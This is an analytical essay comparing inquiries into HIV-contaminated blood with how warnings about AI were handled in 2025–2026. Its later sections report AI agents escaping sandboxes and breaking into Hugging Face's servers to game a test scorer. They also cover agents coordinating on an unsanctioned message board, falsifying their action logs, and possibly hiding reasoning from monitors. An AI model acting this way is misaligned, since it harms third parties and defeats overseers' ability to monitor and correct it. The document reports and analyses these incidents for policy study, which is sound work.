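The Institute of Medicine wanted officials to keep the estimate of a risk separate from the choice of a response. People tend to produce a low estimate when they expect a high one to lead to a decision they don't want. The Institute's example was the blood banks, which estimated the risk at "one in a million" while they were deciding whether to screen donors. The committee thought the blood banks or the FDA might have decided differently about surrogate tests if the CDC had published its own figure and they had used it in a formal analysis.

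Officials should also consider the full range of possible outcomes. In 1982 and early 1983, the FDA and the National Hemophilia Foundation kept dismissing the worst infection scenarios. The committee recommended separating facts from best guesses and from "untested conventional wisdom". Experts would then put numbers on their guesses so that officials could compare each option's expected results.

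The committee preferred partial protection to none, and thought officials too often held out for measures that would remove a risk completely. It gave the blood banks' refusal to ask donors about sex as an example.

It also wrote that "the greater the uncertainty, the greater the need for communication". Officials usually wait until they are sure, but a warning is most useful to patients while experts still disagree, because patients may be able to postpone an operation until the experts know more. The committee told officials to presume that candour would strengthen public confidence, which is plausible but was not one of its findings.

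Finally, the Institute wanted the government to set triggers for action in advance and to match each response to the risk and the quality of the evidence. Some triggers would require only that senior people study the options. The committee had found little evidence that the heads of the health agencies took part in decisions about blood in 1983 and 1984. Every one of those agencies had changed heads between 1982 and 1984.

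A table in the report pairs triggers with actions. For example, if one plasma company tightens its donor screening, every other company must consider why it should not do the same. Alpha Therapeutic's donor-screening questions of December 1982 would have been such a trigger. Under the stricter recommendation in the accompanying text, the FDA should require the whole industry to take steps at least as effective.

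In another example, blood banks must use a partly effective test with minimal risks unless it is certain to become redundant before it does any good. Under this rule, they would have used the hepatitis core test in 1984 instead of waiting for a direct test. They could still have objected that the risks were not "minimal", because the test rejected 6 per cent of donors.

That objection points to a weakness in the table, which contains no numbers. Donald Francis asked in January 1983 for a deadline or a threshold number of transfusion cases, and either would have been much harder to dispute. The table also has no triggers for ending a precaution.

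### Krever's precautionary principle

In Canada about 1,000 transfusion patients caught HIV, and some 30,000 caught hepatitis C. The Canadian Red Cross, which ran the blood system, deliberately used up its unheated concentrate before releasing the heat-treated kind, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Krever Report Released*. Krever also criticised officials for delaying a hepatitis test until a randomised trial had shown it worked.

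Krever concluded that officials should not wait for "complete knowledge of a potential health hazard" before acting, in a passage that Mathias reprints in *The Krever Commission and Public Health*. He said they should weigh how likely and how severe the harm would be, how many people it could affect and how easily they could prevent it. They should act on evidence that a disease may be carried in blood, even if no recipient has yet fallen ill. They should use partial measures when no complete ones exist, and allow for the incubation period when estimating a risk.

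Krever wrote that the more severe the harm, "the lower the threshold should be for taking action". This agrees with the formula for the action threshold, *C*/(*eH*), in which doubling the harm *H* halves the probability needed to justify a precaution. But he also wrote, "If harm can occur, it should be assumed that it will occur." Taken literally, this sets the probability of harm at 100 per cent, which justifies any precaution that costs less than the harm it would avert. It would have justified the 1976 swine flu programme however unlikely a pandemic was. The sentence is a useful reminder not to treat an unproven harm as impossible, but as a rule it contradicts Krever's instruction to weigh likelihood.

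In its response to Krever's interim report, summarised in *CMA brief offers suggestions*, the Canadian Medical Association asked him to consider diminishing returns and limited budgets. Hoey (1998), the editor of the association's journal, called the final report "something of a disappointment" in *The sensibility of safety*. He asked how anyone could arrive at a working definition of "safe" blood, and thought Krever had not made clear who should decide.

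### The British inquiry on risk

The Infected Blood Inquiry's chapter on risk explains why counting cases misleads. The size of a risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, not on how often it has happened. An airline that finds a loose bolt on a wing tightens it without waiting for a crash. The chapter also points out that case counts lag behind infections. British officials had often called AIDS an American problem. The inquiry says they should have asked whether there was any reason to think it would not reach Britain.

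Like the other two, the inquiry rejects the idea that people must tolerate a risk they cannot eliminate. By 1972 Britain was screening all donations for hepatitis B with a test that at first found only about a third of the infected units. In 1998 it decided to remove white blood cells from donated blood as a precaution against variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), the human form of mad cow disease, although nobody was then known to have caught vCJD from blood. Doctors later recorded five confirmed or probable infections from blood.

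The inquiry says officials should check that a precaution does not create worse problems than it solves. Krever's assumption that harm is certain would make this harder. The inquiry also says officials should respond quickly to any "real" risk, but it does not say how probable a risk must be to count as real, which is the question people disagreed about in 1983.

### How many infections could earlier action have prevented?

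The Infected Blood Inquiry concluded that the disaster "could largely, though not entirely, have been avoided". That verdict covers hepatitis as well as HIV, and decisions going back decades. *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations*, a recent review, says that delays around the world caused thousands of preventable infections, but it does not separate infections that occurred before a warning was possible from later ones. January 1983 is a reasonable dividing line, because the CDC presented its evidence to American blood banks that month.

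For people with haemophilia, the warning came too late to prevent most infections. The Multicenter Hemophilia Cohort Study followed patients at five American centres and reported the results in *HIV-1 infection incidence among persons with hemophilia in the United States* (1994). New infections began in 1978 and peaked in October 1982, at 22 a year per 100 uninfected patients. The rate had fallen to 4 by July 1984, and half of the patients were eventually infected. If the rate fell smoothly between those dates, 75 to 80 per cent of the infections had occurred by January 1983. *Blood Safety Changes Ordered* (Shaw, 1995) puts the national total at 8,000 to 10,000 infected haemophilia patients. Perfect protection from January 1983 would therefore have spared about 1,500 to 2,500 of them.

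The researchers note that infections peaked around the time health measures began, but the peak came two months before Alpha questioned its donors and five months before the FDA licensed heated concentrate. Infections probably fell partly because the heaviest users of concentrate had already caught the virus, and the patients still uninfected used less of it.

The timing was similar in Britain. Of the 1,227 haemophilia patients who caught HIV there between 1979 and 1986, half were infected by about October 1982. If the government had withdrawn American concentrate when Spence Galbraith proposed this in May 1983, it could have prevented at most about 600 of these infections, and probably many fewer.

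Nobody could have seen the scale of infection among haemophilia patients from the case reports. The CDC's 1984 update, *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome (AIDS) in Persons with Hemophilia*, lists one American haemophilia patient with AIDS in 1981 and eight in 1982. By then about 7,000 had the virus, or nearly 800 for each patient with AIDS. A careful official who multiplied the nine cases by 100 to allow for the incubation period would have estimated only 900 infections.

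Earlier action against hepatitis could have prevented many of the earlier HIV infections. The Infected Blood Inquiry judged that British laboratories could have made concentrate at least partly safe from hepatitis viruses by 1980 or 1981, without any new technology, if they had started the research sooner. Most British haemophilia patients who caught HIV did so after that. The inquiry says this could have prevented "many" infections. The evidence doesn't allow a more precise estimate, because nobody knows how soon the research would have succeeded or how quickly hospitals would have switched to the safer concentrate.

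Transfusion patients stood to gain more from action in January 1983. The Institute of Medicine quotes a CDC estimate that about 12,000 Americans alive in 1987 had caught HIV from transfusions between 1978 and 1984. Many other infected patients had died of the illness for which they needed blood. If 60 per cent had died, as the CDC assumed in a separate estimate for 1984, about 30,000 people had been infected in total. That would make the average risk about 1 in 900 patients, compared with 1 in 2,300 if only survivors are counted.

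The CDC calculated that up to 7,200 units of blood might have transmitted the virus in 1984. It assumed that donations were infected at the rate found in 1985, 0.04 per cent, and that every infected unit passed the virus to a different patient. At the same rate, about 14,400 infected units would have reached patients between April 1983 and March 1985. The CDC reported that in one region 70 per cent of the traced recipients of blood from infected donors had HIV.

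Published figures for the share of infected donors that the hepatitis test would have caught range from 25 to 62 per cent. The test would therefore have prevented between about 2,500 infections (if it caught 25 per cent of infected donors and 70 per cent of infected units transmitted the virus) and about 9,000 (if it caught 62 per cent and every infected unit transmitted it). About 1,000 to 3,600 of those patients would have survived the illness for which they were transfused. The true number could be higher, because more donations were probably infected in 1983 than in 1985. Chamberland (2001) recounts that the risk from transfusions in San Francisco had grown exponentially before testing began.

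The inquiries were about blood, so they did not examine how many sexual infections better advice could have prevented. Figures for the men from San Francisco's City Clinic allow a rough estimate. About 30 per cent had the virus in 1981 and 67 per cent at the end of 1984. If infections occurred at a steady rate, some 1,200 to 1,500 of the 6,875 men caught it after January 1983. Advice that halved the infection rate from then on would have spared about 550 to 650 of them, and anyone they would have infected.

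These results do not apply to the whole country. *Homosexual Men in San Francisco*, a chapter on simulating the epidemic, explains that its modellers chose the city for its unusually good data, including infection rates from 1978. Most other places had neither San Francisco's infection rate nor its records. But far more Americans caught HIV through sex than through donated blood, so even a small improvement in advice about sex might have prevented more infections than perfect screening of donors.

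### Judging a warning that proved right

The inquiries are limited as guides to other risks because they investigated a disaster, and before most disasters somebody gave a warning that others ignored. An investigator who studies only such cases will conclude that officials should act on warnings sooner. To know whether that is good advice, one would also need to count the warnings that no disaster followed and estimate the expense and harm of acting on them.

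The Institute of Medicine did discuss one false alarm, the swine flu affair. It argued that AIDS was different because its cases were real and growing exponentially, while the swine flu threat never materialised. That distinction was fair in January 1983, but it doesn't help anyone in the position of the CDC's advisers in March 1976, who had 13 real cases and could not know there would be no more.

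The committee described both the danger of hindsight and the opposite danger, that officials' notes from the time can make their decisions look inevitable. The officials "almost uniformly" believed they had done everything they could, while many people with haemophilia believed their doctors and the government had betrayed them.

What people wrote before they knew the outcome is the best answer to the charge of hindsight. On 1 May 1983 *The Observer*, a British newspaper, reported that Britain had only 15 known AIDS cases, but that many more people could be carrying the disease because it took up to three years to appear. Galbraith made the same point in his letter eight days later, and in January Francis had proposed turning away high-risk donors.

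Dissenting memos are weaker evidence than they look. Most difficult decisions have dissenters, and investigators quote the ones who turned out to be right. Nobody seems to have checked how often people like Francis and Galbraith were wrong about other dangers. Joseph Bove's private prediction of more transfusion cases is better evidence, because he was defending the blood banks' policy. Some companies and blood banks also acted early, which shows that the measures were practical.

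The evidence from the time gives less support to the Institute's view that the hepatitis test was reasonable to require. In early 1984, a year after CDC scientists had proposed the test, the agency's own AIDS working group concluded that it would turn away far more donors than were likely to have AIDS. The group thought its main benefit would be to calm patients and doctors. Many officials also believed that AIDS killed about 40 per cent of the people who had it, when it killed nearly all of them. If preventing a fatal infection was worth $1 million, and only 40 per cent of infections were fatal, the test would have been worth its cost only at a risk above about 95 per million patients, instead of 38. The true risk was far higher than either figure, but nobody had measured it.

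The inquiries' criticism is therefore most convincing for precautions that were easy to take, such as asking donors questions or telling patients what officials suspected. Those steps would have been sensible even if the warning had proved false.

### What governments changed

In October 1995 the US health secretary, Donna Shalala, appointed a blood safety director, as the Institute had recommended. Shaw reported that she also removed voting members with industry ties from the FDA's blood advisory committee and gave the CDC a permanent seat on it. The plasma companies' trade association supported many of the recommendations in principle but called many of the Institute's findings "incorrect and without foundation".

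That June the old committee had declined to recommend requiring blood banks to use a new HIV test, which detected p24, a protein from the virus. The members agreed that it was more effective than earlier tests, but thought the benefit too small for the expense. The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, overruled them in August. According to the Institute of Medicine, an earlier trial of the test on 500,000 donors had found no positives. The committee had a good argument this time, even though its industry ties had made its advice suspect.

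Canada went further and replaced the Red Cross with two new blood services, one for Quebec and one, Canadian Blood Services, for the rest of the country. Provincial governments pay for the second, but it does not need their approval for each safety measure. The Privy Council Office records that the federal government also created a Blood Safety Council and gave the health department $13 million in continuing funds for regulation and surveillance. In Britain, the four national blood services now follow a common procedure. They class each risk as intolerable, tolerable or acceptable before choosing a response, and they can take precautions when there is too little evidence for a full assessment.

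Blood is much safer now, but that is not good evidence that the new directors and councils made a difference. Better tests, which now detect the virus's genes within days of infection, explain much of the improvement. In 1995 the risk of HIV from a unit of screened blood in the United States was about 2.4 per million. *Current advances in 2025*, a review by a committee of the blood banks' association, gives a recent figure of 0.23 per million donations. *Risk factors associated with HIV infection in four large Brazilian blood centers* cites estimates of 0.04 per million transfusions for Canada, 0.40 for France and 5.46 for Brazil.

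The new bodies' handling of later threats is more informative. In two cases, Canada acted as Krever had asked. It turned away donors who had spent time in Britain before anyone had clear evidence that vCJD spread through blood, and later evidence showed that it did. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, it also turned away donors who might have been exposed, without waiting for a case caused by transfusion.

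Some of the new caution was excessive. In 1995 Kessler also decided to recommend recalls of blood products that might carry Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and nobody has since shown that the classic form of the disease spreads through transfusion. Some safety measures that blood services have adopted since the 1990s cost millions of dollars for each year of healthy life they save. Critics say blood services have concentrated on rare, frightening risks rather than more common ones, such as bad reactions to transfusions.

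Some precautions also outlasted the reasons for them. By the mid-1990s, American blood banks were turning away any man who had had sex with another man since 1977, and the FDA kept that rule until 2015, three decades after the antibody test came into use. It then required men to wait 12 months after sex with a man before donating, and later shortened the wait to three months. *Current advances in 2025* reports that new HIV infections among first-time donors fell from 2.82 to 1.88 per 100,000 person-years after the change to three months. The shorter wait may not have caused the fall, since HIV was also becoming less common in the wider population, but the increase that supporters of a longer wait had feared did not occur.

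## 2025 and 2026: warning signs from AI systems and how they were received

The inquiries into infected blood could compare officials' public statements with private files that came out years later, but nobody can yet do this for artificial intelligence. Most of what outsiders know about the warning signs of 2025 and 2026 comes from the companies whose systems produced them. Some of the rest comes from government testers, invited researchers and unnamed employees.

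Several of the warning signs involve agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can run programs or use websites for hours while working on a task. Developers test agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting the outside world. Nobody has reported an injury from any of the incidents below.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its servers. The company's own monitoring had detected the attack earlier that week. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events and states that Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

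Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got onto the internet, which the test did not allow, and broke into Hugging Face to look for help with the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

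The longer delay was inside OpenAI. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before OpenAI recognised its own agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents during training | 69 |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees such messages and forbidden internet access | about 55 |
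| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after an internal service fails | 15 |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt, agents start a new message board | 12 |
| 11 July | Agents run programs on Hugging Face's servers | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 4 |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts an investigation | 1 |

The leaders who handled the 5 July failure did not know what the other team had seen in May. They treated it as an ordinary security problem, fixed it and let the tests resume. In 1981 the CDC had a similar information gap between Sandra Ford in Atlanta and its field investigator in New York.

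OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Responding earlier required less hindsight than this suggests. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, so a rule requiring staff to report any breach of that limit to the head of security would have worked in May, without anyone foreseeing the events of July. OpenAI also writes that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company had by then used the incident to improve its monitors. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind at the time of the tests but did not run them on the tests.

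Three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. OpenAI had intended to keep these agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

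The agents' written reasoning makes it fairly clear why. Many had been set impossible tasks and looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because they had also misjudged how the scorer worked. Some noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on, while a few declined to join in. The episode shows that a system can do serious damage in pursuit of something as trivial as a test result, even with no sign of hostility to people.

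The inquiry had limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues write that, except where they say so, this removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so the inquiry did not address why the signs of late May went no further, the most useful question for anyone interested in early warning. The records were also imperfect, because agents had falsified small parts of the log of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated.

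OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model mainly responsible and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also adopted a rule that staff should stop the activity when the most severe kind of alert goes off, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Donald Francis had asked the blood banks for a similar commitment in January 1983 and did not get one.

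The incident received plenty of coverage, unlike AIDS in 1982. Fortune (2026) described intense pressure on OpenAI to explain itself, and its reporter likened Hugging Face's 23-page account to a science-fiction novel. Some of the coverage was imprecise. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) referred to "thousands" of agents on the message board, while Wijk and colleagues had counted about 1,200 in the period they studied. Jen Easterly, who ran the US government's cybersecurity agency until 2025, compared the summer's incidents with the intelligence reports that preceded the attacks of September 2001. In her column, published in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she calls for a weekly government council on AI risks. She acknowledges that not every warning deserves drastic action, but all her historical examples are warnings that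 came true.

Hugging Face also reported, to less notice, that safety filters meant to prevent hacking had hindered its investigation of the attack it suffered. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to use a freely downloadable model instead.

### Nineteen actions in British tests

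The next warning sign came from outside the AI companies. By 10 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had documented 19 unauthorised actions by models during its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Models had tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. These counts don't show that Mythos 5 is more dangerous, because the institute may have tested it much more often.

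The two companies drew different conclusions that month. OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, and slowed its release. By 18 August it had also paused some of its training (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report in which, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it judged that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards it had laid out.

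Anthropic also disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily but that the company had no plans to release. It told reporters that training versions it never means to sell is standard practice (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), so an unreleased model is not in itself a sign of alarm.

By 1 September OpenAI was ready to announce that it would soon release Astra broadly, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public. The planned sales may not have determined any decision, but the people estimating the risk worked for the companies that would pay for the precaution, an arrangement the Institute of Medicine had criticised in the blood banks.

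In one case the government was more alarmed than the developer. During the summer the White House flagged a security weakness in Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The dispute ended in export controls that took its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). If Anthropic was right, the models went offline because of a false alarm, but neither its own assessment nor the White House's can settle whether it was.

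### The pause of September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The public learned of the pause five or six days after it began, and at first the reason was unclear. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked it to different incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed hours before the news of the pause. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) used OpenAI's incident report to trace the pause to the 20 September escape, and added that a kill switch had failed.

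The other incidents had happened in the summer, at least weeks before they were disclosed. OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. In one case, they posted freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, an outside evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Both agencies played down the damage. The commission said nobody had accessed non-public information, and the department found no evidence that its website had been affected.

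The number of other such cases was unknown, perhaps even to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". On 23 October the company described its new precautions in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Training now took place offline, and OpenAI had set its strongest models to attack the barriers. The models found further ways out, which OpenAI listed. That is bad news about the barriers, but a working test should produce such findings, and OpenAI published them about a month after the escape.

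### The president's remarks

On 14 September, six days before the escape, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month, he and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. In early November, according to Reuters, he said, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the country far behind China.

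The November remark was a real change from "hoax", because guardrails are needed only if the danger exists. It differed less from what he had said in late September, because he still objected to anything that would make the United States lose its lead. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

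For years, Reagan's officials could say that they did not know his view of AIDS. Trump, by contrast, expressed several views on AI in under ten weeks, and an agency looking for instructions could have found support in them for either caution or speed.

### Evidence that points the other way

Many people have worried that chatbots could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that tested part of this fear. They gave 153 novices real laboratory tasks of the kind needed to build a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models and the internet completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet.

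This trial is better evidence than most of the warnings because it had a control group and measured what people did at a laboratory bench. But so few people in either group succeeded that it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a range from about 0.75 to 2.6. The trial is also dated, because the novices worked in the summer of 2025 and people were using stronger models by the time the results came out.

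Some of the evidence about agents is reassuring too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. This suggests that ordinary customers face much less risk than the July events imply, though it provides little evidence about research models that run without those protections. Some people at OpenAI regard the intrusion as a one-off that resulted from an unusual test.

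Anthropic's figures need to be read with the same care. It reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs that the testers had designed so that the model could not finish its task without escaping.

### What staff said, and three dismissals

Employees, who know things that outsiders do not, had been warning in public since at least February, when Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that some had resigned in protest. How freely they can speak became a public question in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

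In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to study the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

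Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders could not judge between the accounts. The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, which could happen whatever the reason for the dismissals. An employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question in November would have known what had happened to Korbak but not what information they were allowed to share.

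On 24 November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models.

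It is unclear what share of staff "many employees" represents. The two companies employ thousands of people, and those who are worried have more reason to call a reporter. Their motives are also hard to judge. Staff who own shares lose money if a model never goes on sale, which makes their warning more credible, but talk of a product too powerful to release can also impress investors. The sources were anonymous, so readers could not tell which of them had worked with the models. The head of Anthropic's alignment work, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, had offered some support on the record in September, writing that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

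The November sources' most important claim was that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. OpenAI's main new safeguard after July was to monitor that written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had found little sign of the problem in July, when agents tampered with the record of their actions but seemed to make little effort to disguise their reasoning. If the sources are right, the monitoring that would have caught the July agents may not catch their successors. Outsiders would need transcripts from the newer models to check the claim.

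OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face intrusion supports this last point, since the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI never intended to release.

### Where incidents get reported, and what goes uncounted

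By December 2026 a few laws required developers to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office.

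Both laws focus on harm that has already happened, such as deaths, injuries or serious property damage. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Like the first case definition of AIDS, both laws miss most early signs. They would probably not cover an agent that leaves a message where it should not, as one did on 12 May.

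California's Act also protects some safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal officials, or to managers who can deal with it. It doesn't clearly protect staff who talk to a private evaluator such as METR.

Everything else is voluntary or depends on publicity. Companies publish test results when they release a model, and sometimes a report after an incident. The public AI Incident Database draws mostly on news stories, so it misses incidents that reporters don't cover. Outside investigators need an invitation from the company. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need to include running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff.

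AI companies seem to have records of far more incidents than the public knows about. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic, many of which had not become public. The count includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the cases were not known to have caused any harm.

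The incident total also lacks a denominator, such as the number of tests run. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. At the 1.5 per cent rate Anthropic reported for its hardest escape tests, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 incidents. A rising total could mean that models were getting worse, that companies were testing more, or that they had started looking for incidents. Health officials faced the same difficulty with early AIDS reports, but they had one case definition and one agency to send the reports to. AI developers have neither, and when people run a downloaded model on their own computers, there may be nobody watching for incidents.

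## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over acting on AI risk before proof, and how far HIV is a guide

Officials who wait for better counts of AI incidents may find that the systems have changed by the time the counts arrive. The International AI Safety Reports, which governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, call this the "evidence dilemma". The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse danger, that early action can entrench measures that don't work. It also says that waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Both happened with AIDS. The FDA kept its rule against gay blood donors for three decades after the antibody test made it much less useful, and British ministers reassured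 haemophilia patients while waiting for conclusive proof.

The International AI Safety Reports recommend no policy. The people who do recommend one mostly agree about cheap measures and disagree about expensive ones.

### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence

In 2024 *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. That year Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues made a similar argument against a California AI safety bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

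In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that demanding too much evidence can make evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Industry also pays for much of the research, and a safe record can mislead: the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before the tenth killed its crew. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

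They distinguish rules about what developers may do with an AI system from rules about how developers work, such as a duty to register models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Although ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, it is a reason to adopt a reporting rule now, because the rule reduces that ignorance. They list 15 measures of the second kind and count nine that the European Union had fully adopted by February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

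This is a good argument for rules that demand little of companies, though Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the burden of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". A company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard. Casper and colleagues also complain, fairly, that five of the 17 researchers had commercial ties that the 2024 article did not disclose, but that doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

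The two groups' positions are closer than this exchange suggests. Bommasani later helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposes filling the gaps in the evidence through public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of adverse events. Casper and colleagues had asked for much the same measures.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan, who was one of the 17, and Sayash Kapoor oppose early restrictions. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, with people still in control. They call a catastrophe caused by an AI system with harmful goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but research might settle it. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2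 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question.

They also reject attempts to weigh the downsides of acting against the probability of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody can do either for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters' figures are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

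Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. That includes early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for likely targets. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that restricting access to powerful models would gain a few months at most before other developers caught up. They note that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They concede that governments have done little to build resilience, which needs money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. Their plan is therefore weakest if a serious danger arrives soon.

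The history of AIDS shows a problem with their category of speculative risk. In January 1983, the claim that blood could transmit AIDS was speculative in exactly their sense, because it was either true or false and research would settle it. But patients kept catching HIV while that research was under way. Astronomers could safely keep measuring the asteroid because they had seven years' notice and it did no damage in the meantime.

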